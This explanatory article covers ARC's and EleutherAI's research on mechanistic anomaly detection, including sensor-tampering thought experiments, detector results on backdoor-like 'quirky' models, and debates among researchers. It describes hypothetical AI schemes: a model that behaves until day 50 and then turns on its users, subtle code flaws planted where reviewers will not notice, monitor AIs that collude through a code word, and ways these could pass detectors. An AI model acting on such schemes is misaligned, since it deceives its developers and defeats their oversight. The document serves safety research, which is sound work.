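| Diamond safe → plate looks good | Yes | The trusted data require it |
| Variance of "diamond safe" → covariance of camera and plate | Yes | Explains nearly all of the agreement on the trusted data |
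| Tampering → camera looks good | Yes | Explains the camera's reading after tampering |
| Tampering → plate looks good | Yes | Explains the plate's reading after tampering |
| Variance of "tampering" → covariance of camera and plate | No | Explains almost none of the agreement on the trusted data |

After a clever defense, these links explain both readings and their agreement. After tampering, they explain the readings but not the agreement.

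The same search should work for the glider gun. Any argument that B fires on the new input has to establish that a glider passed through A and met no debris, and explaining the trusted data already requires the step from there to an A-B pattern. ARC therefore classifies gliders from a gun as "hopefully a glider". It says the same, with less confidence, of a glider that reaches B only because some machinery clears the debris ahead of it. That glider is more likely to count if the scientists ask π to explain the delay of exactly 100 timesteps, since its own motion still causes the delay even though the machinery made the trip possible.

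In 2022 ARC mostly set this scheme aside until it knew more about how explanations work.

### Five levers

Xu described the simplest complete case to Filan. A robber is coming, which never happened in training. A predictor takes the positions of five levers as input, all off at the start. Switching on the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth and fifth turn on sensors A and B respectively, whether or not there is a diamond. Each lever costs $1 to switch on.

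An AI looking for the cheapest way to get both sensors on will spend $2 on the fake rather than $3 on the wall. A random search is also more likely to find the fake. If coin tosses set the levers, the last two are both on one time in four, while the first three are all on one time in eight.

There are 32 possible settings, few enough to go through all of them:

| Levers switched on | Settings | Diamond | Sensors | Result under the two-sensor rule |
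|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3, with at most one of 4 and 5 | 3 | Safe | Both on | Accepted |
| All five | 1 | Safe | Both on | Flagged |
| 4 and 5, but not all of 1, 2 and 3 | 7 | Stolen | Both on | Flagged |
| Any other combination | 21 | Stolen | Not both on | No need for the test |

In the seven settings with a successful fake, lever 4 explains sensor A and lever 5 explains sensor B. The developers can leave out the step from those two facts to "both are on", because the sensors rarely went wrong together in training. If the wall is up and lever 5 is off, only the diamond can explain sensor B, so the developers have to include the diamond and accept the plan.

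With all five levers on, the diamond is safe, and Xu remarked that it doesn't really matter if somebody flips the last two as well. But the rule as ARC states it would flag this setting, because levers 4 and 5 explain the two readings without the wall. The false alarm doesn't hurt the owner, because the $3 plan is cheaper and passes.

Another way to get the wall built is to make faking it more expensive. If levers 4 and 5 cost $2 each, the cheapest plan would be to build the wall, and no test would be needed. ARC lists a similar approach among its fallbacks in case different mechanisms turn out to be indistinguishable. It would make sensors so hard to tamper with that doing the task is easier. Christiano finds this frightening to rely on, because the most capable AI systems would still tamper if they could, and only the defenders' physical advantage would prevent it.

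ARC has also proposed a richer experiment, set in a grid with walls, rocks of various colors and weights, and a diamond on a pressure plate. Two cameras report the color of whatever is in front of them. A robot can push things around for 200 timesteps, after which a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. The robot could trap the robber, or it could put diamond-colored objects in front of the cameras and later push something of the right weight onto the plate.

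If the robot uses different objects for the cameras and the plate, the fake resembles levers 4 and 5. But a single rock with both the color and weight of a diamond could set off all three sensors from the diamond's old position, making it a common cause of their readings. If π explains the readings only by "something of this color and weight is on the plate", the rock passes. To reject the rock, π must also explain why that color and weight normally occur together.

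### Both on separately, but not together

To flag levers 4 and 5, the developers need a sub-explanation in which A is on and B is on, but "A and B are both on" doesn't follow. Xu admitted to Filan that this sounds absurd. In ordinary probability it is impossible, because

P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1.

If A and B each have probability 1, then so does "A and B".

This is one of Xu's reasons for not building the heuristic estimator out of a maximum entropy distribution, the probability distribution that is as uncertain as the known facts allow. Like any probability distribution, it has to include the conclusion that both sensors are on. It would seem a natural choice in one respect, because each new argument could add another fact. Xu's other reasons against it include the computation, since for some circuits it is extremely hard to work out which combinations of values are possible.

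Presuming independence doesn't help by itself. If the estimator assigns 1 to A and 1 to B and multiplies them, it gets 1 for both together. It has to treat "both are on" as a separate quantity and calculate it only through links that the sub-explanation keeps. Methods that track covariances separately from averages can represent such links, which is why ARC finds the scheme plausible for them.

A covariance describes many inputs, but the developers have only one, so they again face the question of what a correlation means in a single case. Xu avoids this question by asking about "both are on", which is either true or false on each input. But then the estimator has to leave out a very simple inference while still following every step from the wall to the diamond.

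The scheme also ties the meaning of "the diamond is there" to particular sensors. Filan asked what happens when an AI improves the sensors by doing good, such as curing the illnesses of the people who watch the camera feeds or helping them concentrate, so that their judgments agree more often. Xu wasn't sure whether the test would flag this. As a baseline, Xu would leave upgrades to people. If they added a sixth camera to five old ones, the AI would ignore it until the developers collected new trusted data, which they could check with the other five. Replacing all the cameras at once would be dangerous, because nobody could verify that the new ones work.

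### Five strawberries

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sometimes discusses the task of getting a highly capable AI to put a strawberry on a plate. ARC applies the same idea to this task. It wants to be able to check that the plate will hold a real strawberry, even if the AI has to fight a military campaign to protect the convoy carrying the last one in existence, and even if an equally elaborate plan could produce a fake that no human would ever notice.

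The shape, red color, green stem, seeds and flavor of a strawberry now take the place of the two sensors. These observations normally occur together. A plate holds a strawberry if all of them occur, and if every argument that explains 99.9999% of their correlation in the trusted data also captures their occurrence on this plate. ARC imagines an AI that simulates physics from a starting picture of the world, which includes supermarkets with strawberries in them and seeds with strawberry genomes. The normal reason for the correlation is that objects with all these properties already exist or grow from such seeds, and keep their properties unless disturbed.

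If a robot picks a strawberry in a field and brings it to the plate, ARC counts it as a strawberry because its properties occur together for the usual reason. But π may include people picking and delivering the fruit, and if no robot has ever done so, the delivery is new in the same way as the wall. ARC's answer therefore depends on the added constraint, which allows each observation to have a new cause as long as the observations are correlated for the usual reason.

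ARC rejects the other four:

- **An imitation from a laboratory in New Jersey.** It looks and tastes exactly right, but only because somebody designed it to. π can leave out the fact that people make imitations and still explain more than 99.9999% of the correlation.
- **An atomic replica.** The color and flavor now come from the right physical properties. The unusual part is why those properties occur together, which is that a machine copied them all. It could have copied some and left out others.
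- **A strawberry regrown from a copied genome.** Somebody sequences a strawberry, synthesizes the same genome and grows the plant. The berry develops normally, but its genes occur together because of the sequencing and synthesis.
- **A strawberry smashed on the way and carefully rebuilt.** Its properties survive because of the repair. Normally they survive because nothing smashes the fruit.

Taken literally, the search for the latest common cause would pass the replica, because the arrangement of atoms on the plate causes all the observations and comes later than the plant or the seed. If π had a single item for "a strawberry's arrangement of atoms", the replica would have it, just as a diamond behind a new wall is still "safe". ARC gets a different answer because it treats the pigment, the sugars and the rest as separate properties and asks why they are correlated. It does the same with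 the genes. How far back π goes therefore depends on how finely someone has divided what it finds along the way, so the two sides of grain have to be settled together.

The verdicts also depend on the chosen observations, as ARC acknowledges. The laboratory imitation fails only if the observations are strict enough that hardly any fakes in the trusted data pass them. If the developers looked only at shape and color, plastic strawberries in shop windows might well make up more than one in a million of the cases, and the developers could no longer drop imitations. ARC would ideally give the rebuilt strawberry whatever verdict people would have given the smashed one, which someone making jam would have accepted.

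Christiano at first thought that rejecting the atomic replica was a bug, but became convinced that it is right. If a person asks an AI to move them somewhere, ARC doesn't want it to kill them and put a perfect copy at the destination, even if the AI can point out that the atoms in a body are always changing. This is a strong argument for caution with people, but it is less persuasive about fruit. Growers routinely multiply strawberry plants from runners, which carry the parent's genes, so copied genomes are common. ARC's regrown strawberry fails only because of how somebody made the copy, and few people would refuse to eat it for that reason.

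All five verdicts are predictions about a method that nobody has built. Ramana Kumar, in a comment on ARC's post, called the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a model that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation for its prediction still applies, and Kumar thinks that, by definition, the usual explanation doesn't apply if the model knows this. Christiano disagreed, arguing that people can look for cases in which a model seems to know the difference between two mechanisms but no heuristic argument separates them. Once the formal problems are solved, they can also try the method on real examples of tampering. That is a fair answer, but it means the decisive tests must wait until the hardest part of the work is done.

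### Tampering that stops halfway

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, doubts that any version of the test will accept very new defenses. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to snatch the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place without leaving the vault. The trusted data contain no nanobots. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can find a rule that counts this battle among the usual reasons but treats sensor tampering as an anomaly.

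ARC's other researchers agreed with Matolcsi that a test based only on examples would flag some harmless surprises like this one, but they disagreed about how often. Matolcsi expected a false alarm whenever a robber brought an unfamiliar kind of drill, while the others thought it would take something more outlandish. Matolcsi also wondered whether this was a real disagreement, since nobody had an actual algorithm to discuss.

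ARC's later proposal uses the fact that half-done tampering looks incoherent. Readings from working sensors agree because they all reflect the same world. After tampering, ARC notes, the readings agree because somebody designed them to, so they may not agree if only part of the tampering is done.

In the five-lever example, the fake plan switches on levers 4 and 5. If we delete either of them, one sensor shows a diamond and the other doesn't. The honest plan switches on levers 1, 2 and 3. If we delete any of those, there is no wall and the robber takes the diamond, but the sensors still agree, because both correctly show that it has gone. The developers would use the predictor to work out what the sensors would show after each part of a plan, and reject the plan if the sensors disagreed after any part.

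Matolcsi calls this a clever idea that may be useful in some cases, and regards the two-sensor scheme as its precursor. But in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* the idea seems to have little to do with heuristic explanations. If an AI wrote its plans in English, anyone could delete half the sentences and see what the predictor outputs from the rest. For plans that people can't read, Matolcsi likes the idea of deleting pieces at random or adding noise to the model's activations, which researchers sometimes call "getting the AI drunk". A good explanation might offer a more principled way to choose what to delete, but Matolcsi knew of no concrete proposal for this.

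The number of parts to check is also a problem, though it worries Matolcsi less. A plan with 40 actions has more than a trillion subsets, so the developers would need an efficient way to search for the incoherent ones.

The case is harder when the robber also tries to tamper with the cameras. Suppose the AI protects the diamond and stops the robber from faking the picture on any camera. If we delete half of the AI's actions, the robber may steal the diamond and tamper with some of the cameras. Those cameras would show a diamond while the others showed an empty vault, so the developers would reject an honest plan. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that this is a weakness and has no solution. A test that looked only at the full plan might avoid the problem, because the robber's tampering never reaches a camera when the AI carries out every action. But then the developers couldn't use the contradictions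 that appear when part of a plan is missing.

Tampering may not look incoherent if the AI hires people to fake the readings or builds another AI to do it. If we delete part of that plan, perhaps nobody gets hired, and all the sensors truthfully show an empty vault. As Matolcsi understands it, ARC's answer is to delete parts of the explanation without changing the actions. The hired people's work on each camera would be a separate part of the explanation, and removing one part would make the sensors disagree.

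Matolcsi never understood how these deletions should work, but says he may have missed a sensible version of the idea. An honest plan relies on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and he does not know whether the picture would become incoherent without them. With a camera and a pressure plate it easily could, since a weightless diamond might still appear on camera while the plate registered nothing. The two-sensor rule avoids this problem because it lets developers drop only facts that the trusted data doesn't depend on, and the plate's reading depends on gravity in every trusted scene with a diamond on it.

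The rule has no such answer if the explanation for the hired tamperers is that they are competent and want both cameras to show a diamond. That single reason accounts for both readings and has no separate parts to delete. Filan raised the same objection about an AI that is simply good at getting what it wants. Xu replied that wanting a diamond to appear doesn't make a particular action succeed, so an explanation has to be more detailed, and the details would include interfering with each sensor. Xu also called this area confusing. ARC has suggested a more practical precaution against tampering by proxy, in which people closely supervise an AI's actions for any sign that it is creating or recruiting other agents.

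## A model that behaves until day 50: reasons described too broadly

A reason as broad as "the AI is good at getting what it wants" fits an honest plan and a dishonest one equally well. Filan gave Xu a case in which one broad reason covers everything a model does. Each time the model makes a decision, it goes through the same plan, which is to behave well until day 50 and then take over the world. It then checks the date and follows the plan for that day, so on day 3 it behaves well.

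Suppose the model's developers train it on days 1 to 40 and keep using it until day 60. It does nothing wrong during training, so they find no problems, but on day 50 it turns on its users. One could argue that its reason never changed, since it followed a single plan throughout. If π were only "the model looks up today's entry in its plan and carries it out", the betrayal would pass the test.

### A check that always passes

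Xu replies that this π doesn't explain the good behavior. The model's code shows that it attacks unless the date is before day 50, so a reader will want to know why it never attacked in training. Any explanation must include the lemma (an intermediate result) that the date check always passes on the training data. On day 50 the check fails, so the lemma is false and the explanation no longer applies. Xu told Filan that the developers can then flag the output even if they can't tell what the model is about to do.

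The rule for dropping minor mechanisms leads to the same verdict. Since the check passes on every trusted input, the developers can replace it with the constant "passed" and still explain all of the trusted behavior. This sub-explanation explains none of the model's behavior on day 50. The broader explanation covers both the trusted behavior and day 50, but as Christiano notes in a comment on ARC's post, the day 50 behavior still counts as having a different reason as long as another explanation covers only the training data.

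The lemma has to be worded correctly. "The day is before day 50" and "the day is no later than day 40" are both true throughout training, but with the second wording the developers would flag day 41, when the model behaves exactly as before. The first wording is better because it matches the comparison in the model's code. A neural network may contain no such clean comparison, and then someone has to decide what counts as checking the day.

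### The year 2024

Xu would like to flag anything that stayed constant in training and changes afterwards, but many harmless things also fit that description. Xu gives the example of a model whose training data all come from before 2024. It would be flagged when it first reads a date in 2024, just like the model on day 50. Filan added that the problem can be serious. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, argued with users who insisted that the year was 2023, which no user had told it in training.

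Developers needn't always flag a model's output when the year changes. A model that calculates people's ages by subtracting their year of birth from the current year does the same subtraction in 2024 as in 2023. But suppose a harmless model follows the rule "if the year is 2024 or later, warn the user that this information may be out of date". The developers can replace the condition with a constant and still explain everything the model did in training, so they flag its first warning. As in the plan for day 50, a condition that stayed the same throughout training changes, and the model does something new. The two cases differ only in whether the new action is bad, and the developers wanted a test that didn't require them to judge that.

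### A list of approved mechanisms

These false alarms are tolerable if new inputs keep coming from the same source as the trusted data. The developers can then rely on Xu's list of approved mechanisms, which grows each time a flagged output proves harmless. If a flagged output proves harmful, they take the model offline and retrain it on that case.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of attacking on any given input. It almost certainly won't attack in a million trusted samples, so the mechanism behind the attack won't be on the list, and the developers will flag the attack when it comes. Xu told Filan that after N samples, the developers would falsely flag perhaps one in N harmless outputs.

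A short argument shows when this is right. Take N trusted samples and one new input, all from the same source. Any of the N + 1 could equally well have come last. The last one raises a false alarm only if no other sample shares its mechanism. So if s of them have a mechanism to themselves,

chance of a false alarm = s/(N + 1).

With a million samples and s = 1, the chance is about one in a million. With s = 500, it is about one in 2,000. Xu's estimate is right if only about one mechanism turns up exactly once, which the developers can check by counting. Biologists use the same method, called the Good–Turing estimate, to judge how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they haven't seen. The billion types of object permanence don't meet this condition, because almost every sample would be the only one of its type.

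The argument assumes that the new input could have appeared anywhere in the sequence, which is no longer true when the source of the inputs changes. A million samples from 2023 put no limit on the false alarm rate in 2024. If the model uses the year in a way that needs a new mechanism, every output on January 1 could raise an alarm. People can inspect the first few outputs, approve the mechanism and carry on, but only if they have time and can understand what the AI is doing.

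In an emergency they may have neither. Xu's example is a meteor heading for Earth. One AI responds with an extraordinary plan to deflect it, and another uses the distraction to start a robot rebellion. Neither response is on the list, for the same reason that the first wall against a robber isn't. So the list gives some protection against a model that suddenly turns on its users, but it can't be used to approve a new solution to an urgent problem before people have checked that solution.

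Xu hopes that most new events won't need new mechanisms. Filan asked about an AI journalist covering the brief 2023 rebellion in Russia. Although the event is new, the AI can still look at its camera footage, describe it and send the article to the newspaper. Xu would want an alarm if the AI began inventing things, or wrote as if the rebellion had never happened. Filan then asked about an AI in the Russian military command. This AI has to work out what to do when part of its own army rebels. It has never had to think about that before, so its reasoning is "the same" only in a very general sense.

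### One motive for everything

This generality lets a scheming model through. Filan compared the military AI to a person learning chess. The player has to start thinking about tempo and position, but at a high enough level of description this is the same kind of reasoning as in any other game. At that level, a model that is always waiting for a chance to take over is also doing the same thing throughout, even when it takes over. Xu called this an "extremely valid" objection.

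Oliver Daniels-Koch, another researcher, reached the same difficulty by considering the trusted data. An honest model and a scheming one can give identical outputs on all of it. If the model was scheming from the start, then scheming *is* its normal reason, and it later takes over for that reason too. A test lenient enough to let AI systems respond to new situations would also allow the takeover. David Matolcsi makes a similar argument. A schemer always does whatever will bring it the most power in the long run, which means behaving well in training and betraying its developers later. If developers define the usual reason broadly, the test misses the betrayal, and if they define it narrowly, it raises constant false alarms. Matolcsi never understood why ARC believes there must be a workable definition in between.

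Christiano's reply starts from what causes a model's outputs to vary. In ARC's example, developers train a model to predict videos but get one whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. During training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. Once in use, it decides that false predictions would help a robot rebellion and so lead to more paperclips. The same parts of the model are active in both cases. But on the trusted data, its predictions vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be accurate stays fixed. In the betrayal, its predictions vary with what is useful to say, and perhaps also because its decision to be accurate has changed.

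A formula makes the difference easier to see. Let b be the model's belief about the vault, 1 if the diamond will stay and 0 if it will be gone. Let s be the answer that best serves the model's own purposes, and let h be 1 if the model decides to be honest and 0 if it doesn't. Then its answer is

f = hb + (1 − h)s.

On the trusted data h is always 1, so f = b, and the developers can drop the second term without changing any answers. Now the model plans a theft, with b = 0, s = 1 and h = 0. It answers 1, but the explanation f = b gives 0, so the developers flag the answer. The explanation leaves out the motive because the motive never changes on the trusted data, so it can't account for differences between the answers there.

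Vikrant Varma, commenting on ARC's post, objected that the deceptive reasoning may underlie all of the variation in training, for instance because the model has read ARC's proposal, so π would have to include it. Christiano replied that π can include it. Suppose the model reasons on every input about whether to tell the truth or turn against its developers. In training, the result is always to tell the truth, so a sub-explanation can replace the reasoning with that fixed result. This sub-explanation fails when the reasoning instead leads the model to lie.

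The reply works well for a model that decides separately whether to be honest. But a model might never make that decision. It might score every possible answer by how much power it expects to gain and give the answer with the highest score. It would then follow the same procedure in training and in the betrayal, so "it gives the answer with the highest score" would be true both times.

Erik Jenner, who works on a more experimental approach to anomaly detection, replies that an explanation must also account for why the model thought this particular output would serve its goals. He hopes that any good enough explanation would have to mention whether the model believes it can currently take over.

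Some invented numbers show why it would. Suppose an unnoticed lie is worth 100 to the model, getting caught costs it 10, and an honest answer is worth 0. If the chance of going unnoticed is q, a lie is worth

100q − 10(1 − q),

which is positive only if q is above 1/11, or about 9%. If q never exceeds 1% on the trusted data, a lie there is worth −8.9 at best, so the model is always honest. But nobody can derive this honesty from "it gives the answer with the highest score" alone. They also need the fact that q stayed below 9%. When an input arrives with q at 50%, a lie is worth 45 and that fact no longer holds. It has the same role as the lemma about day 50.

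Jenner applies the idea to AI systems that monitor each other. Developers can train a monitor to report coups by staging fake ones. But real conspirators might share a code word that the developers don't know, and the monitor might report that all is well when it sees it. On the trusted data, the monitor gives that report because it has found nothing wrong, but during a real coup it would do so because of the code word. The report should therefore count as an anomaly, even if the monitor was loyal to the other AIs all along.

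Together, these replies refute the claim that a schemer's betrayal *must* count as normal, but they don't resolve Matolcsi's point about false alarms. An honest model also makes many comparisons that happened to come out the same way throughout training, such as whether a bridge can bear a load, and the developers could replace any of them with a constant. On reflection, Daniels-Koch thought it better to assume that the test catches every abnormal reason, including deception, and to reduce the false alarms afterwards by looking at where the histories of different measurements meet. The case against the schemer then depends on the two-sensor scheme or something like it.

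Developers might also use the explanation before anything goes wrong. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests that if people knew mechanistically why a model predicts well in training, they could work out when its accuracy will fall, for example because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. For the day-50 model, developers would estimate how often the check will fail in use and how much harm will follow. A new year wouldn't matter if it didn't make the predictions worse. But the developers would need some description of future inputs and a measure of accuracy that the model can't tamper with.

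### When the trusted data already contain misbehavior

The scheming model described so far has bad motives but does nothing bad on the trusted data. Matolcsi points out that it may also have done small harmful things in training that nobody noticed. A later betrayal would then have precedents in the trusted data.

Suppose a model that writes code always considers whether a reviewer would notice a deliberate flaw. It nearly always concludes that the reviewer would, and writes sound code. In 0.03% of the trusted outputs, it concludes that the reviewer would not, and leaves a small weakness. The developers believe that all the trusted outputs are good, so "leaves a flaw when nobody will notice" goes on the list of approved mechanisms. One such output in a million would be enough to put it there.

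The rule based on ε is more robust. With ε at 0.1%, the developers can drop a mechanism that accounts for 0.03% of the good-looking outputs, so they still flag a major act of sabotage that comes about through the same mechanism. If the model had left weaknesses in 2% of its outputs, they couldn't drop the mechanism and would miss the sabotage. ARC's rule requires an ε larger than the total share of bad mechanisms, here above 2%, but the developers could then also drop any harmless mechanism with a share of 2% or less. They also couldn't know that they need such a large ε, since they never noticed the weaknesses.

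Describing reasons more narrowly would help here, although it caused the trouble with the 2,000 groups of gliders. If "leaves a weakness in code" and "copies itself to an outside server" are separate mechanisms in π, the first can be common on the trusted data without making the second count as normal. Both would count as normal if the only mechanism in π were "does what it can get away with".

Filan and Xu discussed how developers could know that their data are clean. Xu suggested looking at a sequence of versions of the model, starting with one that has random weights. That version can't carry out any coherent plan, so if the sensors show a diamond, the diamond is there. The developers could then ask whether the diamond appears for the same reason with a more capable version. Xu found this complicated and wasn't sure how it would work. Small changes could also add up if the developers compared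 each version only with the one before. A test that lets 0.1% of the behavior change at each step could let all of it change in a thousand steps, so the developers would also have to compare later versions with much earlier ones.

### A fast model and a slow one

ARC often worked on an easier problem in which nobody has to decide what counts as the same reason. Matolcsi describes it under the name safe distillation. The developers have a model T that they trust, but it reasons at such length that they can't afford to run it on every input. They train a faster model, U, to do the same tasks, and worry that U may be a schemer. They want a detector that takes no longer to run than U does, and that flags an input x whenever

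U(x) ≠ T(x).

This gives "anomaly" a definite meaning. If U attacks on day 50, the attack is anomalous because T wouldn't have attacked. If U warns a user in 2024 that its information may be out of date, and T would have given the same warning, the warning isn't anomalous. The same is true if U builds a wall that T would also have built. For simplicity, Matolcsi assumes that both models answer yes-or-no questions, so that U can learn to agree with T nearly all the time.

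The new standard also depends on U's answers rather than its reasons for them, so U passes if it gives the right answer for a sinister reason and is anomalous if it makes an honest mistake. It also requires T to give good answers on the same unfamiliar inputs that made the original problem hard. Even so, as Matolcsi understands it, ARC thinks it must be able to solve this problem to solve anomaly detection in general.

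Occasional checks aren't enough. If the developers run T on one input in a thousand, they will soon notice frequent disagreements, but they will miss a single betrayal 99.9% of the time. So they need to predict T's answer without running T. This could be possible in principle because U learned to solve the same tasks, so some part of U may contain what is needed. The plan, which Matolcsi calls vague, was to locate that part by finding parts of U and T that play equivalent roles.

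Matolcsi doubts that such parts exist, and gives chess as the extreme case. Let U be a very good chess program and T an exhaustive search. T follows every line of play to the end and picks the best move, assuming both sides play perfectly. It would take far too long to run, but its answers are well defined. U and T often choose the same move. Matolcsi can't imagine how anyone would match U's neural activations to parts of the search to explain why the moves agree, or to detect when U plays a bad move on purpose.

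A chess program can learn that a queen is worth about nine pawns and use this to compare positions, but an exhaustive search doesn't need this value because it checks only how games end. ARC's overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, gives the relative value of a queen and a pawn as an example of something that may have no explanation except that training tuned the weights to match an average. Under its stricter 2026 standard, ARC can no longer treat the queen's value as a brute fact, because chess is a purely computational system.

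Matolcsi thinks more realistic pairs of models are not much easier. U might answer in a single pass through its network while T writes out a long chain of thought. If the models can also search the web or consult people, the reasons they agree include facts about the web and people, which nobody can derive from the weights.

A fast detector may still be possible. In chess, it might compare U's move with U's own assessment of the position. If U rates one move far above the others and then plays a different one, it has probably stopped trying to win. This detector wouldn't need to match anything in U to anything in T, but it would be checking whether U chose its move in the usual way, which is the original problem. Matolcsi similarly concludes that slow trusted models in general make it clear what an anomaly is, but that developers would still have to find anomalies by comparing new cases with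 examples.

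## Language models with two ways of answering: experimental tests

Researchers can test anomaly detectors without a definition of "the same reason", as long as they know which mechanism produced the output in each test case. In 2022 ARC suggested using a behavior X that a model can produce through two mechanisms, A and B. Researchers would give the detector a large set of cases in which X was always produced through A, then check whether it can distinguish new cases of A from cases of B.

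In one of Christiano's examples, X is a character in a story answering a factual question wrongly. Under A, the model doesn't know the answer. Under B, the model thinks that the character doesn't know it or would lie. In another example, the model says yes when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. Under A it believes the first statement, and under B the second. Whether A and B count as one mechanism in this second example depends on how finely mechanisms are distinguished. Someone who wants to know which statement the model believes needs to keep A and B apart, but someone who only wants to know whether the model answers honestly would count them as one.

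Both tests are hard to run on an ordinary model, because nobody can look up what it believed. Christiano therefore also suggested using backdoors, where experimenters train a model to behave normally on clean inputs and differently when a trigger appears. They then know which inputs should activate the second mechanism. In the hardest version, the defender must commit to a detector before the attacker chooses the backdoor.

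### Alice, Bob and a city's longitude

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built models that fit the format more closely. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, which made 96 "quirky" models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a fixed, unreliable rule when it names Bob.

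| Task | Question | When Bob says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Its longitude is above 0 (east of Greenwich) |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | It is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Addition | Is this sum right? | The result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | It contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words |

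Bob is sometimes right. Sydney is south of the equator and east of Greenwich, so Alice says no and Bob says yes. Tokyo is north of the equator and east of Greenwich, so both say yes. The Tokyo example therefore fits Christiano's format, with "yes" as X, latitude as A and longitude as B.

The experimenters know which mechanism should be at work because they wrote the training answers. They can also ask the same question under both names and check that the answer changes. This shows which rule the answers follow, but not quite how the model computes them. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict Alice's answers to easy questions. On Bob's hard questions, the best kind of probe still recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. The model apparently works out much of the truth under either name but doesn't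 use it in its answers under Bob's, so A and B probably share a good deal of computation.

For the first anomaly detector, Mallen and colleagues recorded these probes' predictions at every layer on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, then measured how far each new set of predictions fell from that pattern. They tested the detector on the hardest quarter of Alice's and Bob's questions. The best versions averaged an AUROC of about 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a random anomalous case gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Since both groups of test questions were hard, the detector couldn't score well based on difficulty alone.

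A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still raise many false alarms. Suppose the anomaly scores of normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 1% of normal cases then catches about half of the anomalies. If one output in 10,000 is anomalous, the detector will raise about 50 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones per million outputs.

### Sixteen names on each side

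With only two names, a detector can succeed by noticing that a prompt doesn't contain "Alice". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder to use by including 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The trusted data had easy questions and four of the Alice-like names, and the test data had hard questions and twelve other names from each group. On Mistral, the extra names made a standard detector perform worse, or at least no better, on every task except modular addition, so its original scores probably depended partly on the names.

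New names don't remove the clue completely. To answer as trained, the model has to sort names into two groups, so its activations must encode whether a name is Bob-like. A detector could respond only to that information, not to how the model reaches its answer. An earlier update from EleutherAI contains a hint of this. On the population task, one type of measurement already separated Bob's cases from Alice's at the first layer, perhaps because changes there can erase the "Bob" label. EleutherAI hadn't checked that explanation.

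The scores on questions like the one about Tokyo don't settle it either. One detector that Johnston and colleagues ran on Mistral scored 0.828 where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, and 0.790 where they would differ. So it could flag Bob without a wrong answer, as anomaly detection requires, but a detector of Bob-like names could do the same. One possible control is a third group of names that the model learns to tell apart from Alice's but for which it also answers correctly. If the detector flagged that group, it would be responding to the names.

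### Activations and attributions in place of an explanation

None of these detectors has an explanation π. Most use the distribution of activations on the trusted data. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new set of activations lies from the trusted average, giving more weight to differences in directions where the trusted data vary little. The local outlier factor compares the density of points around a new point with the density around its neighbors. Johnston and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which represent activations as a small number of active features, and counted the active features in each new set of activations that had never been active on the trusted data.

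Attributions are closer to ARC's idea because they concern what influenced the answer. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's preference between yes and no would change if one attention head (a part that moves information between words) produced only its average output. The detector then looks for unusual patterns in these estimates. A variant called probe shift instead estimates the effect on a probe that predicts the model's answer.

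Johnston and colleagues distinguish online detectors, which see only trusted data in advance, from offline ones, which also see the unlabeled test data. These are some of the average AUROC scores:

| Detector | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
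| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder, count of new features | not reported | 0.737 |
| Probe trained on common misconceptions | 0.642 | not reported |
| Change of answer after a rephrased prompt | 0.506 | not reported |
| Activations, quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The quantum entropy score is based on directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data. This works well when many anomalies share one mechanism, as Bob's answers do. It would help much less with a model that acts against its developers only once.

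EleutherAI's earlier *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* covered only Mistral. Its best online detector, the Mahalanobis distance on activations, averaged 0.871, higher than the 0.816 in the later paper, and its best offline detector averaged 0.936. Attribution-based methods beat activation-based ones on one task, which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, but the update reports that none did so consistently. Combining the two didn't help much either.

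### Where the detectors failed

The averages hide large differences between tasks. For each model, this table gives the average over online detectors and the best score any of them reached:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
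| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Implication | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

Some of the low scores come from problems with the model and the data rather than the detectors. Llama never properly learned to answer differently under Bob's name on several tasks, so there was little to detect. (The paper's two lists of these tasks differ slightly, but both include hemisphere and science questions.) For the science questions, the right answer was also "true" for over 99% of the easy ones and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even Alice's test cases were very different from the trusted data.

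The detectors' poor results for Llama on population and sentiment are real failures, because Llama had learned Bob's rules on those tasks. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model can develop anomalous behavior of practical importance that the team's methods don't reliably detect. The team gave further work on the method a lower priority.

What best predicted success was how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

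S = (distance between the two averages)² / (total variance of the activations).

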